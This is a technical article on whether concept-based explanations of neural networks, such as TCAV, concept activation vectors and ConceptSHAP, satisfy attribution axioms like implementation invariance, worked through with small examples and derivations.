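# Do concept-based explanations of neural networks satisfy attribution axioms such as implementation invariance?

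## The attribution axioms and how concept-based methods work

An attribution method scores each input feature of a model by its contribution to the model's output. In an image classifier, the features are pixels and the scores form a heat map over the picture. People use these methods because a trained neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, and they cannot tell from its weights why it classified one photograph as "zebra" and the next as "horse". Concept-based explanations serve the same purpose, but they score human concepts such as "striped" instead of input features. Most of them look for those concepts in the activations of a hidden layer, which are the numbers the network computes between its input and its output.

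Researchers often judge attribution methods by axioms, which are properties that any acceptable method ought to have. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) used axioms because the empirical tests they considered could not distinguish between a bad attribution method, a misbehaving model and an artefact of altering the data. They borrowed the framework from economic research on how to split the cost of a project among its users. Their axioms concern input features. Determining whether methods that score concepts can satisfy them requires exact definitions of the axioms and the methods.

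### Attribution on two features

The attribution problem arises even for a function of two variables. Let F(x₁, x₂) be the smaller of x₁ and x₂, with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). A baseline is a reference input that represents the absence of signal, often a black image for image networks. The output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and an attribution method has to divide that rise between the two features.

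Sundararajan and colleagues give two answers. Integrated gradients, their own method, moves both features from baseline to input together along a straight line. x₁ is smaller than x₂ all along that line, so x₁ gets a score of 1 and x₂ gets 0. The Shapley–Shubik method switches the features to their input values one at a time and averages over all orders. Whichever feature is switched second produces the entire increase in output, so each gets 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues thought a preference for either result "somewhat subjective", which seems fair. Both methods account for the full change in output but define contribution differently, and axioms are better at ruling out bad methods than at identifying a single good one.

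### The axioms

Aᵢ(F) denotes the score a method gives feature i when it explains the network F at input x against baseline x′. Two networks F and G are functionally equivalent if F(z) = G(z) for every input z, whatever their weights or architecture.

- *Strict implementation invariance:* if F(z) = G(z) for all z, then Aᵢ(F) = Aᵢ(G) for every i. Functionally equivalent networks always receive identical explanations.
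- *Sensitivity (a):* if x and x′ differ only in feature i and F(x) ≠ F(x′), then Aᵢ(F) ≠ 0. A feature whose change alone changes the output gets a non-zero score.
- *Sensitivity (b), or dummy:* if ∂F/∂xᵢ = 0 everywhere, then Aᵢ(F) = 0. A feature that the function ignores gets zero.
- *Attribution completeness:* Σᵢ Aᵢ(F) = F(x) − F(x′). The scores sum to the output minus the baseline output.
- *Linearity:* Aᵢ(aF + bG) = a·Aᵢ(F) + b·Aᵢ(G). The scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores.
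- *Symmetry:* if swapping features i and j never changes F, and xᵢ = xⱼ and x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ, then Aᵢ(F) = Aⱼ(F). Interchangeable features with equal values get equal scores.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) uses the older name for sensitivity (b), "dummy". A similar axiom applies to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. If v(S) is the gain a group S can make, a dummy is a player i who adds nothing to any group, so that v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S), and the axiom gives that player zero. The players can be concepts as well as pixels.

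The plain gradient fails even sensitivity (a), which looks like a weak requirement. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z), a standard building block of neural networks, is the larger of z and 0. The output rises from 0 at a baseline of x = 0 to 1 at an input of x = 2. Because the function is flat beyond x = 1, its gradient at x = 2 is zero, so using the gradient as the attribution gives x a score of zero even though x alone caused the change. Attribution completeness is a stronger requirement, and they derive sensitivity (a) from it. Strictly, the derivation also requires features unchanged from the baseline to score zero, which holds for integrated gradients. Symmetry does not apply to the example of the smaller number, since the two features have different values there.

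The case for implementation invariance starts from a fact about training. A network often has more parameters than its function needs, so two settings of the weights can compute the same function, and training may end at either of them depending on the random starting point. Sundararajan and colleagues hold that an explanation should not change with such an accident. To attribute an output is to assign credit for it to the inputs, and this description makes no mention of how the network is built. They offer a pair of small networks as an illustration:

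N₁(x₁, x₂) = ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )

N₂(x₁, x₂) = ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

The expressions inside the outer brackets differ when x₁ is below 1, but neither is positive there, so the outer ReLU turns both into 0. The networks are therefore functionally equivalent. At the input (3, 1) both output 1, although the first hidden unit's value is 3 in N₁ and 2 in N₂. DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass a score backwards from layer to layer, give N₁ and N₂ different attributions at this input.

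### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients gives them the same. Its formula is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ ( x′ + t(x − x′) ) dt.

The formula averages the gradient of the output with respect to feature i along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the feature's change from baseline to input. It satisfies implementation invariance because it depends on the network only through the gradient of the whole function F, and the map from inputs to outputs determines that gradient. A computer calculates the gradient by working back through the hidden layers, but the chain rule guarantees the same result however those layers implement F.

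For N₁ and N₂, the integral can be calculated by hand (own calculation). The path from (0, 0) to (3, 1) consists of the points (3t, t), where both networks output ReLU(2t − 1). The gradient is zero for the first half of the path and (1, −1) for the second half. Feature x₁ therefore scores 3 × ½ = 1.5 and feature x₂ scores 1 × (−½) = −0.5. The scores add up to the full change in output, 1, as attribution completeness requires. For real networks, Sundararajan and colleagues replace the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, which they found accurate to within 5 per cent. They use more points if the scores do not satisfy completeness.

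They also claimed that, among methods that integrate gradients along a single path from baseline to input, only integrated gradients respects symmetry. Later authors found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add an axiom, affine scale invariance, that makes the claim true for paths along which no feature reverses direction. Under this axiom, shifting or rescaling one feature and adjusting the model to compensate must not change the scores. For example, a model that takes a temperature in Fahrenheit should get the same explanation as a version that takes Celsius and converts it first. A hidden layer's units of measurement are a by-product of training, unlike those of an input, which someone chose and gave a meaning.

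### TCAV step by step

A heat map explains one image at a time, and the viewer has to guess what about the bright pixels mattered. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method in which the user names a concept and gets a single number for its influence on a whole class. Most later concept methods either build on TCAV or are presented in contrast to it.

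The method splits the network in two at a layer the user chooses, so that F(x) = h(g(x)), where g is the part of the network up to that layer and h is the rest. Let hₖ be the score that h gives to class k. For an input x, g(x) is a list of activations, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron in the layer. F does not determine g, which is why methods that use a layer's activations have difficulty with implementation invariance.

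1. Collect examples of the concept, say photographs of striped things, and a comparison set of random photographs. The concept need not be among the labels the network trained on, and Kim and colleagues ran some experiments with only 30 pictures.
2. Pass both sets through g and fit a linear classifier that tells their activations apart.
3. Take the normal to the classifier's decision boundary, the direction that leads most directly to the concept's side, and scale it to length one. This vector v is the concept activation vector, or CAV. A CAV obtained in this way is a discriminant CAV.
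4. For each input x of class k, compute the concept sensitivity S(x) = ∇hₖ(g(x)) · v. It is the rate at which the class score changes when the activations move a little way along v.
5. Count the positive signs. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which S(x) > 0.
6. Repeat the whole procedure with fresh random photographs, typically 500 times, and test whether the scores differ from those of a meaningless direction.

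For the last step, Kim and colleagues' paper uses a two-sided t-test against a fixed score of 0.5, but the published code compares the scores with those of random CAVs, which come from classifiers trained on random pictures alone. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, noticed the difference, asked the original authors about it, and then followed the code.

An invented case shows the arithmetic (all its figures are own calculations). Suppose the chosen layer has two neurons with activations a₁ and a₂. Two striped photographs land at (8, 4) and (4, 7), and two random ones at (5, 0) and (1, 3). The linear classifier with the widest margin between the sets has its boundary at 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂ = 5.5, so the CAV is v = (0.6, 0.8). Let the rest of the network compute the zebra score as

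h(a₁, a₂) = a₂ − 2·ReLU(a₁ − 6).

Suppose four zebra photographs have activations (4, 6), (5, 7), (2, 5) and (9, 6). For the first three, a₁ is below 6, so the gradient of h is (0, 1) and the concept sensitivity is 0.8. At (9, 6), the gradient is (−2, 1) and the sensitivity is −1.2 + 0.8 = −0.4. Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

The test is needed because a meaningless direction can get a perfect TCAV score. In the same example, suppose a classifier trained on two batches of random photographs happens to yield the direction (0, 1). All four zebras then have a sensitivity of 1 along it, so the score is 1. TCAV also ignores the size of the sensitivities and counts only their signs, so the original score of 0.75 would not change if the fourth sensitivity were −400. Schrouff and colleagues explain that TCAV uses signs because the scale of the derivatives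 is unknown, which makes raw values hard to compare. If h were linear, as it is for the raw class scores at the last hidden layer of an ordinary classifier, every zebra would have the same sensitivity and the TCAV score could only be 0 or 1.

### Other concept-based methods

Skipping the classifier makes the direction faster to find. A mean-difference CAV points from the average activation of the comparison examples to the average activation of the concept examples. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) computes it as the concept average minus the average of both sets together, which gives the same direction, and reports speed-ups of up to 63.6 times over the usual support vector machine, a linear classifier that maximises the margin. If the activations of both sets follow Gaussian distributions that spread equally in all directions, the result matches Fisher's linear discriminant,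 a classical statistical classifier. The paper calls its conditions for agreement with the support vector machine strong, and in general the two directions differ. In the invented case they coincide at (0.6, 0.8). Adding a third striped photograph at (12, 9) would leave the classifier's normal unchanged, because the new point lies far from the boundary, but would turn the mean difference to about (0.70, 0.72).

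Both kinds of CAV assume that a flat boundary can separate examples with the concept from examples without it. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) points out that this may fail even in a network that separates its classes well. For example, tigers and zebras both have stripes, but their activations may lie in opposite corners of the activation space, with those of lions and cows between them. The paper instead fits a classifier with a curved boundary and treats the space on the concept's side as a region. Its TCAR score is the share of a class's inputs whose activations fall inside that region. The score doesn't use gradients, so it measures how often a class carries the concept but not how h uses it. With the straight boundary of the invented case, three of the four zebras fall on the striped side, so the TCAR score is also 0.75. But the three zebras counted are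 not the same as before, because they exclude (2, 5) and include (9, 6), where more stripiness lowers the zebra score.

Concept Gradient drops the flat boundary and keeps the derivative. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, represent the concept by a function c, typically a copy of the network fine-tuned on concept labels, and ask how much the class score changes per unit of c. For one concept the answer is

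CG = ∇c · ∇hₖ / ‖∇c‖²,

with both gradients taken at the chosen layer or at the input itself. If c is linear with slope v, this differs from concept sensitivity only in dividing by the squared length of v, where TCAV divides by the length. Suppose the concept function in the invented case is c = 3a₁ + 4a₂, whose slope has length 5. The first zebra's concept sensitivity is still 0.8, while its Concept Gradient is 4/25 = 0.16. The shortest step that raises c by one unit has length 1/5, and it raises the zebra score by a fifth of 0.8. For several concepts at once, Bai and colleagues replace the division with a matrix pseudo-inverse, which takes overlaps between the concepts into account.

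Schrouff and colleagues proposed Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity, which applies the idea of integrated gradients to the hidden layer. It averages the concept sensitivity along a straight line from a baseline activation a′ to the actual activation a, then multiplies this average by (a − a′) · v, the distance the activation moved in the concept's direction. For the zebra at (5, 7) with baseline (0, 0), the distance is 8.6 and the average sensitivity is 0.8, which gives 6.88 out of a total rise of 7 in the zebra score. To score a whole class, the method averages these values over the class's examples instead of counting how many examples have positive sensitivity.

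All of these methods take concepts one at a time, or at least start from concepts that a user has supplied. ConceptSHAP starts from a set of concept vectors and asks what the set is worth as a whole. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure this with a completeness score η. They keep only the concept readings of each input, translate them back into activations as well as they can, run h on the result, and record how much of the network's accuracy above chance survives. ConceptSHAP then divides η among the m concepts by the Shapley value:

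sᵢ = Σ w(S) · ( η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S) ), with w(S) = (m − |S| − 1)! |S|! / m!,

where the sum runs over all groups S that leave concept i out. Say that concept 1 alone reaches η = 0.5, concept 2 alone 0.3, and both together 0.9. Concept 1 gets the average of 0.5 and 0.6, which is 0.55, and concept 2 gets the average of 0.3 and 0.4, which is 0.35 (own calculation). The shares add up to 0.9. That total is a measure of model completeness, of how well the concepts suffice to recover the model's outputs. Attribution completeness is a different property and concerns scores that add up to one particular output.

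The vectors can come from the network without any concept labels. ACE, an early method of unsupervised concept discovery, cuts images into segments, clusters the segments, and treats each cluster as a concept. Yeh and colleagues search for vectors that make η large, with an added term that rewards each vector for lying close to its nearest image patches and far from the other vectors. On a classifier of film reviews, they found four concepts with a completeness score of 0.97. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) describes many such methods as autoencoders, in which an encoder turns the activations into a few concept values and a decoder rebuilds the activations from them. One can then delete a concept, decode, and measure how much the prediction changes. Strictly, this explains the rebuilt predictor h(D(E(g(x)))),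 where E is the encoder and D the decoder, and its output may differ from that of the original network. In all these methods, a person still has to look at examples and name the concepts.

Concept bottleneck models build the concepts into the network. In the strict form that Kůr and colleagues define, the chosen layer has one unit per concept, each with a value between 0 and 1, and h receives only those values. The usual supervised version uses annotated examples to train each unit to match its concept. The explanation of a prediction consists of the concept values and how h combines them, so no CAV is needed. Looser variants pass richer values to h, such as unbounded scores or a whole vector for each concept, which can carry information beyond the concept's presence.

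The table sets out what each method reads, what labels it requires and what it returns.

| Method | What it reads | Labels it needs | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Gradients of the whole function between baseline and input | None | One score per input feature |
| TCAV | Activations at one layer and gradients of h | Concept and comparison examples; class labels | Share of a class's inputs with positive concept sensitivity |
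| Mean-difference CAV | Activations at one layer | Concept and comparison examples | A direction, for use in place of the classifier's normal |
| Concept Activation Regions | Activations at one layer, no gradients of h | Concept and comparison examples; class labels | Share of a class's inputs inside the concept's region |
| Concept Gradient | Gradients of the network and of a concept model, at the input or at one layer | Concept labels | Change in class score per unit of the concept, for each input |
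| Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity | Activations at one layer and gradients of h along a line from a baseline | Concept and comparison examples | A signed score for each input, or its average over a class |
| ConceptSHAP | Concept readings at one layer and the accuracy of h on rebuilt activations | Class labels; a given set of concept vectors | Each concept's share of the completeness score |
| Unsupervised concept discovery | Activations at one layer, in some methods also the output of h | No concept labels | Concept vectors or an encoder, for a person to name |
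| Concept bottleneck model | Its own concept layer | Concept annotations during training, in the supervised version | Concept values for each input and a prediction that depends on them alone |

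## What implementation invariance can require of a method that reads hidden layers

The differences between the hidden values of N₁ and N₂ cannot affect integrated gradients, but they can affect a concept score, because methods such as TCAV use those values to compute it. The axiom therefore needs restating for such methods, and this can be done in more than one way.

### What goes into a concept score

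Let T(g, h; D) be a concept method's score, such as the TCAV score of "striped" for the class "zebra". As before, g is the network up to the chosen layer and h is the rest. D is everything the user supplies: the concept pictures, the comparison pictures, the class pictures and any random draws.

Some authors consider implementation invariance empty for ordinary attribution. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) treat attribution as computed from an input and a function f, and in a footnote they call the axiom "pointless" if it refers to functions and not to algorithms. Under that definition, two networks that compute the same f must receive the same attributions for the same input. Sundararajan and colleagues make a similar point about the cost-sharing literature, where the axiom is implicit because economists work with the cost function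 directly. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) also define attribution on functions, but they note that a wider definition could include the model's implementation. DeepLift and T(g, h; D) need the wider definition, and the axiom has content for them because they can violate it.

*On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) points out that black-box explainers, which use only a model's outputs, satisfy implementation invariance automatically. A concept method could do the same by painting stripes onto photographs and measuring the change in the zebra score, but the result would not describe any hidden layer.

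*A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) claims that the axiom extends easily to methods that do not use attribution. This is only partly true of concept methods. When a user supplies the concept, both networks share its name and examples, so it makes sense to require equal scores for "striped". (With unsupervised discovery, the networks do not share even these, because the seventh concept found in one has no counterpart in the other until someone matches them.) The difficulty is deciding what to hold fixed. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which attributes outputs along a causal graph of the input features, keeps the graph and its mechanisms fixed while the model varies. It takes implementation invariance to mean "comparing two models under one shared explanation setup". The pictures in D fit this description, but the layer does not, because the user chooses it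 as part of the setup and it is also part of the model. "The fourth layer" may hold quite different things in two equivalent networks, and one of them may have no fourth layer.

### Three demands

What the axiom requires of T depends on how much may vary between the two computations.

- *Strict implementation invariance:* if h(g(x)) = h′(g′(x)) for all x, then T(g, h; D) = T(g′, h′; D). The networks may have any architecture, and the user may split each at any layer.
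- *Reparameterisation invariance:* T(g, h; D) = T(φ∘g, h∘φ⁻¹; D) for every φ in a stated set of changes. Here φ changes the coordinates of the layer, and the next layer undoes the change before doing its usual work.
- *Layer invariance:* if F = h₁∘g₁ = h₂∘g₂ are two ways of splitting one network, then T(g₁, h₁; D) = T(g₂, h₂; D).

All three depend on the user either fixing the random draws or comparing average scores over many draws, because TCAV can give one network two different scores if the comparison photographs change.

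### Changes that leave the function intact

A claim of reparameterisation invariance needs to specify which changes it covers. For example, suppose a layer a = ReLU(Wx + b) feeds into the next layer as Va + c, where W and V are weight matrices.

- *Permuting units.* Reorder the rows of W and b, and reorder the columns of V to match. A layer of only ten units has 3,628,800 orders.
- *Positive rescaling of ReLU units.* Multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a number k > 0 and divide its outgoing weights by k. This works because ReLU(kz) = k·ReLU(z) for positive k. It fails for negative k, since ReLU(−1) is 0 while −ReLU(1) is −1.
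- *Adding units with no outgoing effect.* Give the layer a new unit that computes anything at all, and set its outgoing weights to zero.
- *Any invertible linear map at a linear layer.* If the layer has no ReLU, so that a = Wx + b, replace a with Aa and V with VA⁻¹ for any invertible matrix A. The new units may be mixtures of all the old ones. A ReLU layer does not allow this, because the ReLU acts on each unit separately, but one can insert an extra linear layer behind it and mix the activations there.

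*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) names permutation and positive rescaling as the main symmetries of ReLU networks. Unlike the other changes on the list, adding units is more than a change of coordinates. F stays the same, but a new unit may hold information that the layer previously lacked.

The invented two-neuron network can be rewritten so that h, the computation after the hidden layer, becomes a different function while F stays the same (own calculation). The original zebra score was h(a₁, a₂) = a₂ − 2·ReLU(a₁ − 6), which is 0 for the zebra with activations (9, 6). If the first neuron's activation is multiplied by 10, that zebra moves to (90, 6), and the next layer has to compute a₂ − 2·ReLU(a₁/10 − 6), which is again 0. If instead the layer is linear and a₁ + a₂ replaces a₁, the zebra moves to (15, 6), and the next layer has to compute a₂ − 2·ReLU(a₁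 − a₂ − 6), which is also 0.

For this reason, the proof that integrated gradients is implementation invariant doesn't carry over to a hidden layer. The proof covers two implementations of one function, but a change of coordinates replaces h with another function. The input layer has the same problem. The 2019 survey cites a study that added a constant to every input, a test that plain gradients passed and integrated gradients failed. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, explains that the experimenter in such a test also adjusts the first layer's biases so that all later computations and the output stay the same. A baseline of zero no longer marks the same point once the inputs have shifted. Integrated gradients can fail this test and still satisfy strict implementation invariance, because the adjusted network is a different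 function of its inputs.

### Which demands imply which

Strict implementation invariance implies the other two, since changing coordinates or layers leaves F unchanged. Always reading a fixed layer, such as the third hidden layer, does not avoid layer invariance if the two networks may differ in depth. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so an extra ReLU layer can copy them. Inserting one after a network's second layer makes the new third layer a copy of the second. A method that satisfies the strict axiom must therefore give the same score at the original second and third layers (own derivation).

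Neither of the weaker demands implies the other. The best accuracy any linear classifier can reach in detecting a concept stays the same after any invertible linear map of the layer, but it may fall from one layer to the next as the network discards information. Conversely, the distance between the average activations of the concept pictures and those of the comparison pictures, averaged over all layers, does not depend on a choice of layer, but it changes when any layer is rescaled.

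Layer invariance and invariance to changes of coordinates do not together amount to the strict axiom. Suppose the concept is "x₁ is above 0.5" and each network's score is the best linear detection accuracy in any of its hidden layers. This score satisfies layer invariance and does not change under permutation, rescaling or any other invertible linear map of a layer's units. In N₁, the hidden unit ReLU(x₁) separates x₁ = 0.4 from x₁ = 0.6. In N₂, the unit ReLU(x₁ − 1) is zero at both values, and the other unit depends only on x₂. The two networks therefore get different scores even though they are equivalent. No change of coordinates can turn N₂'s hidden layer into N₁'s, because N₂'s has lost information about x₁ that N₁'s keeps.

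Another option is to rewrite the network before explaining it. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) proposes this for attribution methods that pass scores backwards by layer-specific rules. These methods may give different scores when a network performs two linear operations in a row, such as a convolution and a batch normalisation, than when it combines them into one. Converting each network to a canonical form that computes the same function removes the discrepancy. For ReLU networks, the first step in converting to Kutomanov's canonical form is to scale each unit's parameters to length one and compensate in the next layer. A concept method applied after conversion gives equal scores to all networks that share a canonical form.

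However, the agreement is partly a matter of convention. One could equally well scale each unit to have the same variance over a dataset, and rescaled copies of a network would again agree, but perhaps on a different score. A canonical form also removes only the changes its designer anticipated, so a form that handles order and scale does not reduce the difference between N₁ and N₂.

### Equal on all inputs, or equal on the test data

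Agreement on a test set doesn't prove that two networks are functionally equivalent. The changes listed above preserve F by construction, apart from rounding errors, so equivalence can be shown algebraically. Not all of the literature requires equal outputs for every input. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review, defines the axiom for all inputs but cites, as an evaluation of it, a comparison of feature importance scores across random initialisations of a model. Separate training runs seldom produce the same function, so differences between their explanations need not violate the axiom.

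The looser reading, which applies invariance to models that agree on the data, also cannot be satisfied together with sensitivity (b) and attribution completeness (own derivation). Suppose two features are always equal in the data, and let F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and G(x₁, x₂) = x₂. F and G agree on the data, so they would have to receive the same scores. By sensitivity (b), x₂ gets zero in F and x₁ gets zero in G, so both features get zero in both models. But the output rises from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 1), so attribution completeness requires the scores to sum to 1.

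Janzing and colleagues use the same kind of data to criticise a version of the Shapley value that replaces missing features with values that typically occur with the remaining features. This version depends on the model only through its behaviour on realistic data. With F = x₁, input (1, 1) and both values equally common, the used feature x₁ and the unused feature x₂ each get a score of ¼, and the scores for G are the same (own calculation). The method is invariant in the looser sense, but it gives a nonzero score to a feature the model ignores.

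If every zebra in a dataset stands on dry grass, one network may rely on the stripes and another on the grass, and both may label every test picture correctly. They would label a zebra in the snow differently, so their functions differ, and strict implementation invariance allows them different explanations. The looser reading would require the same explanation for both because they agree on the test pictures. That would hide which concept each network relies on, which is what users most often want to find out.

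### Two programs with the same outputs

It is harder to decide what an explanation should do when no input could ever separate the networks. Let p be the strength of dark bands in a picture, q the strength of pale bands between them, and r the degree to which the picture shows a horse's shape. Each lies between 0 and 1. Something is striped if it has both kinds of band, and a zebra is a striped horse. Here are two programs for detecting zebras (all figures in this example are own calculations):

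A: s = ReLU(p + q − 1), output = ReLU(s + r − 1)

B: t = ReLU(q + r − 1), output = ReLU(p + t − 1)

Both programs output ReLU(p + q + r − 2) for every permitted input. In program A, if p + q is at least 1, substituting for s gives this expression. If p + q is less than 1, s is 0, and both the output and the expression are 0. The same argument applies to B with the letters exchanged. For a perfect zebra (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature a third of the credit in both programs.

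The hidden layer of A holds s and r, where s is the concept "striped". The hidden layer of B holds p and t. A striped shirt, (1, 1, 0), and a shirt with dark bands only, (1, 0, 0), both produce the hidden values (1, 0) in B, so no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can tell them apart from that layer. B therefore reaches its answer without computing the concept. A single unit could also compute ReLU(p + q + r − 2) directly, with no hidden layer for a concept method to read.

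Strict implementation invariance requires the score for "striped" to be the same in A and B, so the score cannot reveal which program computes stripes. This doesn't matter to someone who only uses the programs to label pictures, but it may matter a good deal to someone who plans to modify them. Suppose a developer freezes the first layer and trains a new last layer to recognise striped shirts. In A, the new layer only has to copy s. In B, the task is impossible because the frozen layer gives the same values for shirts that need different labels.

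A and B also respond differently to editing. Fixing s at 1 in A removes the stripes requirement and makes the output r, so A counts every horse as a zebra. No change to the last layer of B can do this, because a plain horse, (0, 0, 1), and an empty picture, (0, 0, 0), both have the hidden values (0, 0). A developer who knew only F could not predict either outcome.

Not everything that affects later training belongs in an explanation, though. Rescaling the unit s in A by a factor of 10 makes one step of gradient descent on its outgoing weight change the output a hundred times as much, because the gradient and the activation that the weight multiplies are both ten times larger. A smaller learning rate corrects this, but no learning rate can make B's frozen layer encode stripes.

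As an intermediate case, suppose B has an added unit that computes s but has an outgoing weight of zero. The layer now contains the concept, and a fine-tuned last layer could use it, but it doesn't affect the current output. A score should reflect the concept if the user wants to know what the layer contains, but not if they want to know what the prediction uses.

### Whether invariance is worth requiring

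The case for the axiom is strongest when the explanation concerns behaviour. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to keep accidents of training out of explanations, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn warn that without the axiom, scores may contain information about the architecture. An applicant who wants to know why a bank's model refused a loan has no use for such information. Programs A and B would make the same decision on every application, so any change to an application that altered one program's decision would also alter the other's.

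A related argument concerns faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the way a model reaches its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, find that many evaluations implicitly assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg take no position on whether the assumption is true. A and B are a counterexample to it on any ordinary understanding of "reasoning process". Defining a model's reasoning as its input–output function would save the assumption, but a faithful explanation would then have nothing to describe beyond that function.

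Dembinsky and colleagues reject the assumption. Their review grouped the evaluation measures of 362 publications under seven desirable properties and deliberately left out agreement between explanations of different models. They argue that models may reach the same prediction by entirely different reasoning, and they cite work by Anders and colleagues on models with the same external behaviour and radically different inner workings. Their argument mostly concerns models trained on the same data, which need not be exactly equivalent. The example of A and B extends the argument to models that are exactly equivalent.

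The same review still counts it as a fault if an explanation changes when an experimenter shifts the inputs and adjusts the first layer to compensate. These positions are compatible because the later computations stay the same in the shift test, so there is no new mechanism to explain.

Other researchers want to describe the implementation itself. In mechanistic interpretability, they try to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network to find out whether the network resembles A or B. *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017) similarly distinguishes a function from a model that captures a system's mechanism. One of its examples is navigation, where a traveler can reason with a map or follow a list of left and right turns. Both may lead to the same destination, but only the map helps if a road is closed.

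The user's purpose often determines which axioms are appropriate, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, seems too pessimistic here when it says that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Questions about a finished model's behaviour call for strict implementation invariance, whereas questions about how the model works or how it will respond to editing require a method that can violate it. Layer invariance is appropriate for an unqualified claim such as "stripes matter to this network's zebra score", and only among layers that still carry the concept. It is unnecessary if the claim names its layer.

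Reparameterisation invariance is the easiest requirement to accept, at least for permutation and rescaling, because these change neither what the network does nor how it does it in any way that is likely to matter to a user. Arbitrary linear maps are more contentious, because they preserve everything a linear classifier can read from a layer but change what each unit responds to. They should therefore leave an explanation in terms of directions unchanged, but would change one in terms of single units.

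A method can fail on one pair of networks and still be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider proofs by counterexample unproductive if they only sort methods into faithful and unfaithful, because almost every method fails somewhere. They call for measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models and tasks, or for particular regions of the input space. For a concept score, this means measuring how much it shifts under the coordinate changes that training actually produces. A TCAV score for stripes violates the axiom whether it moves from 0.75 to 0.74 or drops to 0.2, but only the larger change would alter what a user concludes.

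## Proofs and counterexamples on implementation invariance

A linear change of coordinates at a hidden layer shows which concept scores depend on the layer's coordinates. Let z = g(x) be the layer's activations, h the rest of the network, and A an invertible matrix. If z̃ = Az replaces z and the next layer undoes the change, the rest of the network becomes h̃(z̃) = h(A⁻¹z̃) and the function F stays the same. Concept sensitivity is the product of a gradient and a concept direction, so whether it changes depends on how A affects each of them.

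### Gradients, mean differences and normals

By the chain rule, the gradient becomes ∇h̃ = A⁻ᵀ∇h, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. If A multiplies one unit by 10, the gradient with respect to that unit shrinks to a tenth. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) proves the same rule for the input gradient of a network whose output does not change when a symmetry transforms the input.

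Multiplying the activations z by A changes the mean difference m to m̃ = Am, because the average of Az is A times the average of z. Adding a constant to every activation doesn't affect the mean difference, because the constant cancels when one average is subtracted from the other.

The normal w of a classifier changes in the same way as the gradient. For the new classifier to give every example the same score as before, w̃ · Az must equal w · z, so w̃ = A⁻ᵀw. Fisher's linear discriminant meets this condition. As Schmalwasser and colleagues note, its normal is proportional to Σ⁻¹m, where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each set of examples. The new covariance is AΣAᵀ, and (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹Am = A⁻ᵀΣ⁻¹m. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) prove the corresponding result for unpenalized logistic regression. If one unit's activations grow by a factor γ, dividing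 that unit's weight by γ gives every example the same probability as before, so rescaling the best weights for the old activations in this way gives the best weights for the new ones.

The two kinds of concept activation vector (CAV) therefore lead to different products:

mean-difference CAV: ∇h̃ · m̃ = ∇h · m

discriminant CAV: ∇h̃ · w̃ = ∇hᵀ(AᵀA)⁻¹w

Similarly, a journey of 10 kilometres at 2 euros per kilometre costs 20 euros, and it still costs 20 euros when expressed as 10,000 metres at 0.002 euros per metre. The gradient is like the rate, since it gives the change in class score per unit of activation, and the mean difference is like the distance, so their product does not depend on the unit of activation. A discriminant normal is also a rate, the change in evidence for the concept per unit of activation, so its product with the gradient does depend on that unit.

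For the discriminant CAV, the product of the gradient and the normal keeps its value for every gradient and normal only if AᵀA is the identity matrix, as it is for rotations, reflections and permutations of the units. The product keeps its sign in every case only if AᵀA is a multiple of the identity, which also allows scaling all units by the same factor. For any other A, (AᵀA)⁻¹ changes the direction of some normal w, and some gradient then has a positive product with w and a negative product with (AᵀA)⁻¹w.

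How easily the sign flips depends on the angle between the gradient and the CAV (own derivation). If A stretches some directions up to s times as much as others, a positive sensitivity can become negative only if the cosine of that angle is below (s² − 1)/(s² + 1). For s = 10 this limit is 0.98, so almost any sensitivity could change sign. For s = 1.1 it is 0.095, still far above the typical cosine of about 0.003 between two random directions in a layer of 100,352 units. In large layers, modest rescaling could therefore reverse a weak sensitivity.

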